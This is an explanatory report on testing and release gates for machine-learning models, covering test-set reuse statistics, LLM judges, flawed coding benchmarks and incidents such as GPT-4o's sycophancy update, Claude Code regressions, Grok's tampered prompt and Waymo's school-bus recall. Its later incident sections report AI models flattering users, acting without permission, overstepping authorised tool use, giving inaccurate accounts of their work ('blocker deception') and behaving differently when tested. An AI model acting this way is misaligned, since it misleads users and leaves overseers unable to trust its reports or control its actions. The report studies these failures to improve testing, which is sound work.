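| 32 versions, with results hidden from developers | about 63,000 |
| 32 versions, with each pass or fail shown to developers | about 157,000 |
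| 32 versions, with a fresh test set for each | about 2,028,000 |

The third figure covers the worst case, in which the developers use every verdict to fit the test set as closely as they can. If they mostly ignored the verdicts, the test set would stay reliable for longer, but the manufacturer can't easily measure how much they ignore them.

A company can also stay at 63,000 by replacing the test set whenever a version passes. Until then, every verdict on the set has been "fail", so the developers have learned very little from it, because only one history of verdicts is possible at each step. Once the set is replaced, they can use the old one to study their model's errors. Renggli and colleagues recommend this approach for gates that versions rarely pass, such as one that requires a 10-point improvement.

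These guarantees depend on keeping the photographs from the developers. In Hubis and colleagues' system, software encrypts the test set, and only the people who label it can decrypt it. Developers work with a separate validation set that they may inspect freely. The system shows them how far the model's results on the two sets differ, and requests a new test set when it can no longer guarantee that the old one represents real use. The system assumes that labellers and developers don't exchange information in other ways. On the tablet line, the manufacturer would have to enforce that separation, because an expert who labels cracks may sit next to the engineer who trains the classifier.

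Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many users, assuming each label takes two seconds. If an expert needs 30 seconds to examine a tablet photograph, 63,000 labels would take about 530 hours.

### Labelling only the disagreements

The manufacturer usually wants to know whether a new version is better than the one in use. A direct comparison requires more labels because the gate has to estimate two accuracies and allow for errors in both. With the same tolerance and risk, 32 comparisons need about 267,000 labels if developers don't see the verdicts and 642,000 if they do.

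However, two versions of a model often agree on most cases, and Renggli and colleagues use this to reduce the number of test tablets needed. When the versions give the same verdict on a tablet, they are both right or both wrong, so the tablet doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on at most 10 per cent of tablets, the difference varies much less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Bennett's inequality, a sharper formula, then reduces the two figures to about 29,000 and 67,000.

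The gate can also run both versions to find the photographs on which they disagree, which requires no labels. Experts then label only those photographs. For a single comparison with at most 10 per cent disagreement, the system needs about 22,000 photographs but only 2,188 labels.

The old and new classifiers in the earlier example disagreed on 450 of 10,000 tablets, or 4.5 per cent. If the manufacturer first confirms that the disagreement rate is below 5 per cent, the same formula gives a requirement of about 11,300 photographs and 560 labels. At 30 seconds per label, the labelling would take under five hours. Photographs from shadow mode would work well because they come from the line itself.

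Renggli and colleagues tried their gate on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to detect emotions in text. The gate required each new model to beat the last accepted one by two percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 test items, but the 5,509 available were enough because the predictions of successive models differed on at most 10 per cent of items. The gate kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth. The developer would have preferred the eighth, but accuracy on the test set supported the gate's choice.

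These savings apply only to the comparison. If the old and new classifiers both miss a certain kind of crack, they agree on those tablets, and nobody labels them. The new version can therefore pass every comparison with the same dangerous weakness. The manufacturer also needs a fully labelled test to measure absolute performance, though it may not need to repeat that test for every small change.

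### Why overall accuracy says little about a rare defect

Suppose one tablet in 2,000 is cracked. A random test set of 46,000 photographs then contains about 23 cracked tablets. A classifier that misses all 23 loses 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, a twentieth of the tolerance, so the release gate wouldn't reliably stop it even with a test set this large.

The manufacturer can instead set a separate requirement for each kind of defect, as the draft PIC/S rules allow, and collect cracked tablets specially for the test. The formula then applies to the number of cracked tablets. The manufacturer would need about 46,000 cracked tablets to measure the share that the classifier catches to within one point at the same level of risk. At the natural rate, that means searching 92 million tablets. With a tolerance of five points and a risk of one in 100, it would need 921 cracked tablets, which means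 searching about 1.8 million.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it allows for any true rate, including 50 per cent. Renggli and colleagues point out that exact calculations with the binomial distribution need fewer examples. The manufacturer could also cheaply crack tablets on purpose, but results for cracks made with a tool might not hold for cracks made by the press. None of these methods makes it practical to demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing alone.

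Counting photographs can also overstate the evidence. The formula assumes independent draws, but tablets from one batch share the same powder, press and lighting. A test set of 46,000 photographs from a single shift measures performance on that shift precisely but provides little evidence about the next batch. The manufacturer should therefore spread the photographs over many batches, machines and weeks.

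### Regression tests for language models and agents

A gate that compared a language model's batch report word for word with an approved one would reject the report nearly every time, because the wording can vary even when nobody has changed the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and earlier failures whenever someone changes the model version, prompt template, retrieval method or main document collection. The tests allow differences in wording but check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. For a batch report, they might check that the batch number and the count of rejected tablets match the database.

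Developers can test such a gate by deliberately giving it a bad change. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), developers removed key safety constraints from a system that handled support tickets. The share of answers that followed the company's policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the change both times. It also rejected a subtler change that lowered the share by 8 and 2 points. Each test used 60 tickets, so a fall of 2 points is about one ticket. A gate sensitive enough to react to one ticket may also reject many harmless changes.

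The problem is greater for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, because a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent for scientific calculations. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the agent succeeded in 81 per cent of runs. At least one run succeeded in 99 per cent of groups of three, but all three succeeded in only 52 per cent. In groups of ten, all the runs succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A company could truthfully advertise the 99 per cent figure, but 11 per cent is closer to what a user who needs the right answer every day would experience.

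For this reason, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) counts a test case as passed only if several runs all succeed. It requires every case to pass for rules on safety and authority, but accepts a pass rate such as 95 per cent for ordinary quality. This is stricter than a single run but still not proof. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 5 per cent of runs would pass all five runs of one case 77 per cent of the time. With 20 such cases, it would pass all 100 runs less than 1 per cent of the time.

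Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide between pass and fail. He calculates that detecting a 10-percentage-point drop in one task's success rate takes about 100 runs, if the gate may raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and miss a real drop 10 per cent of the time. Checking 50 tasks would take about 5,000 runs and, at $5 to $15 for a complex run, cost $25,000 to $75,000, which is too much to spend on every commit.

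Sequential testing saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an agent used to succeed in 90 per cent of runs, and the maker wants to know whether the rate has dropped to 80 per cent. Software keeps a ratio, starting at 1, of how likely the results are at 80 per cent to how likely they are at 90 per cent. Each failure doubles the ratio, because the chance of failure is 20 per cent at the lower success rate and 10 per cent at the higher one. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With Bhardwaj's error limits, the gate reports a regression if the ratio reaches 18 and a pass if it falls to about 0.105. From the start of the test, five failures in a row are enough for a regression verdict, and 20 successes in a row are enough for a pass.

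Bhardwaj reports that this method reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent in trials with five models and three kinds of task. He also compared records of the steps that agents took, which he calls behavioural fingerprints. These detected changes 86 per cent of the time where pass-or-fail results detected none. A change in an agent's steps may be harmless, so comparing fingerprints is better suited to starting an investigation than to blocking a release. The results come from the tool's own developer. His 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, far less than the complex runs in his cost estimate.

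Repeated runs of the same task also tend to give similar results, because the agent may pass some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Running 20 tasks 50 times each produces 1,000 results, but if the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.5, those results estimate the average success rate only about as well as 39 independent ones. Adding tasks therefore improves the estimate much more than repeating the same ones.

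*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses a method that allows for this. For each task, the researchers subtract the number of successes under one version from the number under the other. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences 20,000 times to see how often chance produces a total as large as the real one. They used this method to test extra checks meant to stop agents from acting too early. In the most favourable comparison, agents acted too early only without the checks in 11 pairs of runs, and only with them in four. The method gave a p-value of 0.12, so chance could easily explain the difference.

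### Models as judges

Software can check a batch number, but it can't easily check whether a report explains a problem clearly, so many companies use another language model to mark the answers. This costs much less than paying people and can run automatically on every change.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested such a gate at Amazon. Agents served simulated shop and airline customers, and a language model scored the conversations. The researchers compared its scores with checks of what each agent had done, such as whether it had changed the right booking. Across 25 configurations of 14 models, the ranking by the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the language model scored the worse agent higher in 31 per cent of pairs, compared with under 1 per cent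 of pairs that differed more.

Some of those errors are unavoidable, since the measured success rates of nearly equal agents are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 31 per cent figure runs from about 12 to 50 per cent. The result still matters for release gates, because a new version usually differs only slightly from the old one.

The study also found that people's satisfaction was a poor indicator of whether the agent had completed the task. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they found satisfactory, 57.5 per cent had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample. A judge given the agent's actions and the company's rules did better. In a larger set where 40 per cent of conversations failed, only 20 per cent of those it accepted had failed. The manufacturer should therefore give a judge the inspection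 records along with the report, since a report with a wrong reject count may read just as well as a correct one.

It may seem that a judge's mistakes cancel out as long as the company uses the same judge for both versions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows why they may not. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time gets a score of

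0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The new version is also right 60 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge accepts half of them. Its score is 0.74, so it appears to have improved by 4 points. Correcting the scores using the judge's error rates on the old version doubles this false improvement to 8 points, because the corrected figure for the new version is (0.74 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 68 per cent.

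Li looked for this effect in 35 published sets of results from one coding agent running with different models and settings. The agent was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI system repairs open-source software and hidden tests check the repair. Three language models judged the repairs without seeing the test results. The median share of failed repairs accepted ranged from 40 to 66 per cent across the three judges. The judges accepted more failed repairs from stronger agents, even on the same problems. Corrections based on the previous version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

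Judge-based release decisions differed from test-based ones in 11 of 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge found an improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in the other three it missed one that the tests had found. Li's simulations had predicted more disagreements for a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent. No judge in these comparisons confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be worse, but one did on a smaller set of customer-service conversations. It rated an agent 17.8 points better than another, although that agent's success rate was 9 points lower, because it had marked the other agent down for a habit that the success measure did not cover.

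Li concludes that companies should check a sample of both versions' current outputs by a more reliable method. Adding the judge's judgments to 80 checked coding problems made the estimate only about 5 per cent more precise, so a judge saves little checking when the versions perform similarly. The study is a preprint by one author, and its reference results come from tests that sometimes reject correct repairs.

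### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified was meant to prevent that problem. Each of its 500 tasks pairs a description of a fault in an open-source project with tests based on the project programmers' repair. In 2024, OpenAI had three software experts review each candidate task and removed tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. AI companies then widely used the benchmark to report progress.

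In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, or about 82. Because the audit covered only these harder tasks, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 per cent of it.

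Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared in the original repair but not in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. Other tests were too broad. One set checked repairs for three separate faults when only one was in the description, so an engineer who followed the description exactly would have failed.

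The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of the original repairs when prompted. This is a more serious form of the wear that Renggli and colleagues calculate, since the models had learned from the test material itself and not just from verdicts. Their scores could rise without the models getting better at repairing unfamiliar software. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

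OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, followed by human judgment, found 27.4 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers found 34.1 per cent broken. Some tests checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the automated review. A release gate with such tests would approve unfinished work, with no failed test to prompt a closer look.

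These findings also affect the study of judges, because some verdicts counted as mistakes may have been correct. When Li asked another model to examine repairs that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, it disagreed with the test result in 23 per cent of cases. That model may make the same mistakes as the judges, so only an engineer or better tests could settle individual cases.

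The equivalent problem for the tablet classifier is a wrong label. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) shows examples from the widely used image collection ImageNet, including a pie labelled as a pizza and a rooster and a peacock labelled only as a rooster. If an expert overlooks a faint chip and labels the tablet "good", a better classifier that rejects the tablet is marked wrong. When experts mislabel 1 per cent of the test photographs, a perfect classifier scores only 99 per cent, and a larger test set with the same rate of mistakes doesn't help.

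The manufacturer can have two experts label each photograph independently and send their disagreements to a third. It can also ask experts to recheck every photograph where a new version of the model disagrees with the label. But if they recheck only these, they will mostly fix labelling errors that count against the new version and miss those that count in its favour. They also need to check a sample of the photographs where the new version and the label agree.

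### What a pass means

When a program passes its release gate, the approved build has given the expected answer on every test. An engineer who has read the code can often conclude that the build will also give the expected answer on other inputs.

Suppose the classifier scores 99.2 per cent on 46,000 correctly labelled, randomly chosen photographs that its developers have never seen. We can then say with 99.99 per cent confidence that it is right on at least 98.2 per cent of all tablets from the same source. This bounds its average accuracy but does not identify which tablets it may get wrong, and those could include every tablet with a rare crack. If the manufacturer introduces a blue coating that never appeared in the test set, passing the test gives no assurance about blue tablets.

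## What happened when updates to deployed models went wrong?

Several companies have released updates that passed their tests but had faults in behaviour the tests didn't measure. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies themselves, which have little reason to describe a fault that nobody outside noticed or a bad version they repaired before release. The published cases therefore help to explain how updates fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

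### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When OpenAI trains a model on its own scored answers (reinforcement learning), the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

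According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal that had restrained sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new changes each shift the balance 0.2 points towards flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem, because the candid answer would still lead by 0.1 points. When both changes are applied, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points and training favours it.

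OpenAI tested the combined model, and most results were good. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

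The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used to train the model. If people tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test are biased toward it. The tablet manufacturer would make a similar mistake if it trained the classifier on one hurried inspector's labels and then asked that inspector to grade the result.

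OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they took care not to cause new problems.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce even small updates, and to block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. That last promise is the hardest to apply consistently, because testers who spend days with a new model will nearly always dislike something about it. Someone still has to decide how much unease justifies blocking a launch.

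### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. As with the company's serving faults of 2025, the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

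On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

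The second change, on 26 March, contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Engineers wanted to delete the older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make the session cheaper and faster to resume. Because of the error, the software kept deleting it at every later turn. The model continued with less and less record of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

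This error got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests, automated verification and the staff's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which none of the tests reproduced, and two unrelated experiments hid it inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released the repair on 10 April. A simple test could have caught the error by setting the clock forward by an hour, sending several messages and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there after the last. The expected result is exact, so the test would need no statistics.

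The third change was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April. The new model Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

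A loss of this size is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 per cent of 500 independent tasks, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a true loss of 3 points can look like chance. Someone who runs many evaluations will also eventually find one that shows a drop, even if the model has not got worse. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the drop, though the same tasks may have been unusual for both.

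Each change affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to tell the reports from ordinary complaints, and neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems. Some outside evidence supports its eventual account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes, although Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. InfoQ also relays one user's report that the instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A public history of the prompt, with a hash for each version,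 would help settle such disputes.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version that customers use. It will gradually release changes that might trade away quality, with a waiting period to look for problems.

The company also tried its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the deletion error. Opus 4.7 found the error when it could read the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known error, examined after the event, and does not show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

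### Grok's edited prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt contained an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, including in replies to people who had asked about something else.

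The edit was never tested. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. X users noticed Grok's strange replies and reported them publicly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed the edit. Grok appeared to behave normally again the next day. xAI did not identify the person responsible.

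xAI promised additional checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can read and criticise them. Publication helps outsiders to notice an unwise instruction, but the published file is not necessarily the one on the servers. Someone who can bypass internal review could also change the live prompt without updating the public copy. A stronger control would make the servers refuse any prompt without a second person's digital signature, and compare the hash of the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes.

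The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt for an incident in February. If both explanations are accurate, the company had reason in February to look for ways around its review process, but left one open for about three more months.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

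Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

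The older feature had not changed, but the predictions it used as input had. An impact analysis could have found that the feature depended on those predictions, but not how they would shift beside a stopped bus. Waymo would have had to test that situation to find out. The recall form does not list the checks that the August release passed.

Even a test on real buses might have missed a rare failure. Suppose the new version failed in one of every 1,000 encounters. A trial with 500 encounters would have about a 61 per cent chance of showing no failures, while a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would commit about three violations a week. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. A simulation that repeats the dangerous scene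 many times is therefore more useful than ordinary mileage.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, though engineers recognised its cause only later. On 17 October the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a news report of a taxi driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month Waymo's engineers studied a rise in such events and found the fault. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district in Austin, Texas, found its cases separately by checking its bus camera recordings after the Atlanta incident. No bus driver had reported one.

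Waymo wrote a new version of the software rather than going back to the earlier one. The new version no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and Waymo installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the fault. The recall form describes changes to the cars' software but no change to how Waymo tests releases.

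Violations continued after the repair. The Austin district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's assurance of 5 November, in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, but that cannot explain an incident on 1 December, when a taxi passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Blad reports that by late January the district had counted 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children travel to and from school, but the company declined.

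Another case, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo taxi stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Better predictions would not have prevented this, but Waymo could design the car to require answers from more than one person before it moves.

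Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the same few moments. Waymo claimed in December that its update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That could be true even though violations continued, but doing better than careless drivers does not show that the update removed the fault.

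On 9 November 2026 the regulator announced a review of the repair, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's published count doesn't show this, since 19 of its 23 incidents were already in the district's letter from November 2025. The regulator must be counting later reports, reports from other places, or both. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

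Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether a learned component was at fault. The changed method of prediction could be a learned model, a set of written rules or a mixture, and Waymo left the cause field on the form blank. The repair, as described, sounds like a change in which of two aims takes priority, which engineers could write as an ordinary rule. There may also be several causes, because Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, whereas Austin's police had cited its cars 20 times by early December.

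### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in October to succeed GPT-6 Astra, the company's most advanced model. The update was meant to complete long tasks with less human help, and it was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. But in internal tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays reporting from the *Wall Street Journal*.

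These faults may be connected to the improvement, because training that rewards a model for finishing more tasks can also reward it for continuing when it should stop to ask. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

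Unlike the GPT-4o team, the testers had measurements of the behaviour that worried them. OpenAI had already published GPT-6 Astra's results on a new set of tests, including whether a model stays within its authorised scope. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the press reports do not identify them. Without the scores or the required minimum, outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was. OpenAI may also have been more cautious because it was under scrutiny for several incidents in which its agents had broken into or probed other organisations' systems.

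OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had held back the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. According to a passage from the new model's system card (the maker's report on a model's tests and risks), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

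Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough to accept what remained, or given more weight to other improvements. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 cannot show which, because it leaves out GPT-6.1. The system card also reports that the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

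### Which faults were ordinary?

The released updates failed for several reasons, and some for more than one.

| Change | Main cause | Who noticed the harm | Time until the company undid or replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Missing test, overruled warning | OpenAI, from early use and feedback | about 5 days |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Known cost, misjudged | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Ordinary software fault, missing test | Users | 15 days |
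| Claude Code: shorter answers | Missing test | Anthropic, in a broader evaluation after complaints | 4 days |
| Grok's prompt | Bypassed control | Users | about a day |
| Waymo's August release | Clash between two functions; role of learning unknown | Waymo, journalists and a school district | about two months after wide release, with the repair still in question |

Ordinary software controls could have prevented the Grok incident, because separation of duties works the same way for a prompt as for a payroll program. They could also have caught the deletion error in Claude Code, which was a mistake in conventional code with an exact expected result. The lower effort setting was a product decision, and a trial with a small group of users would probably have shown Anthropic how much they disliked it.

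The GPT-4o update and the instruction to write shorter answers are different because the harm came from how a learned model responded. A reviewer could read the instruction's 25-word limit, find it sensible and have no way to tell that it would make the model worse at programming. Similarly, no one could find GPT-4o's sycophancy by reading the code that counted thumbs-up clicks.

Even so, established software practices would have helped both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies are tempted to test settings less thoroughly than code, and a prompt looks like a setting, as CrowdStrike's pattern files did. Anthropic found the effect of its instruction when it ran a broader evaluation, which it could have run before release. OpenAI knew of the risk of sycophancy, had written rules against it and had heard from uneasy testers, but it had no measurement of sycophancy and nobody with the authority to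 stop the release on weaker evidence. Measuring a known risk is ordinary engineering, even when the behaviour is learned. Faults that nobody has thought to measure are harder to catch, and for those a company depends on gradual release, attention to complaints and an old version that it can restore quickly.

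## What can an auditor establish about a model whose workings cannot be read?

Suppose an outside auditor visits the tablet manufacturer while the written rule is still in use. The requirement is that no tablet with a dark area above 0.4 mm² reaches packaging. Starting from that requirement, she finds the line of code that compares the area with the limit, the test with a 0.45 mm² speck, and the result of the last test run. She can also start from any line of the program and look for the requirement it serves. If there is none, the line may belong to a forgotten function like Knight Capital's Power Peg. Engineers use the term "traceability" for this two-way link.

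For the classifier, the requirement might be to reject at least 99 per cent of cracked tablets. The auditor can trace this requirement to the labelled photographs of cracks, the training run, the weights file and the test result, but she can't tell which weights detect cracks or what a given weight is for. Raji, Smart and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that engineers often struggle to interpret a model's weights, let alone relate them to the system's requirements.

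### Why structural coverage does not carry over

For aircraft software whose failure could cause a crash, the usual standard requires a demanding form of code coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the tablet program ejects a tablet if a sensor confirms that one is in place and the camera finds either a large speck or a deep chip. Four tests are enough:

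| Test | Tablet in place | Large speck | Deep chip | Eject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the speck, tests 1 and 3 only in the chip, and tests 2 and 4 only in whether a tablet is in place. Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions there are 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy MC/DC.

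Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure the coverage. If no test shows that the chip condition matters, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the condition has no purpose and the engineers should remove it. MC/DC shows that the tests have exercised every condition a programmer wrote, but, like simpler kinds of coverage, it does not show that the program is correct.

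Researchers have tried to find an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks, such as the one the classifier uses. A network is made up of neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to the share of a program's statements that its tests run. In DeepXplore's experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish a narrow set of tests from a broader one, which ordinary code coverage can hardly do for a network.

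In other experiments, high neuron coverage looked far too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites work in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual failures can remain at 100 per cent coverage. The two sets of figures probably differ so much because coverage depends on the network and the threshold.

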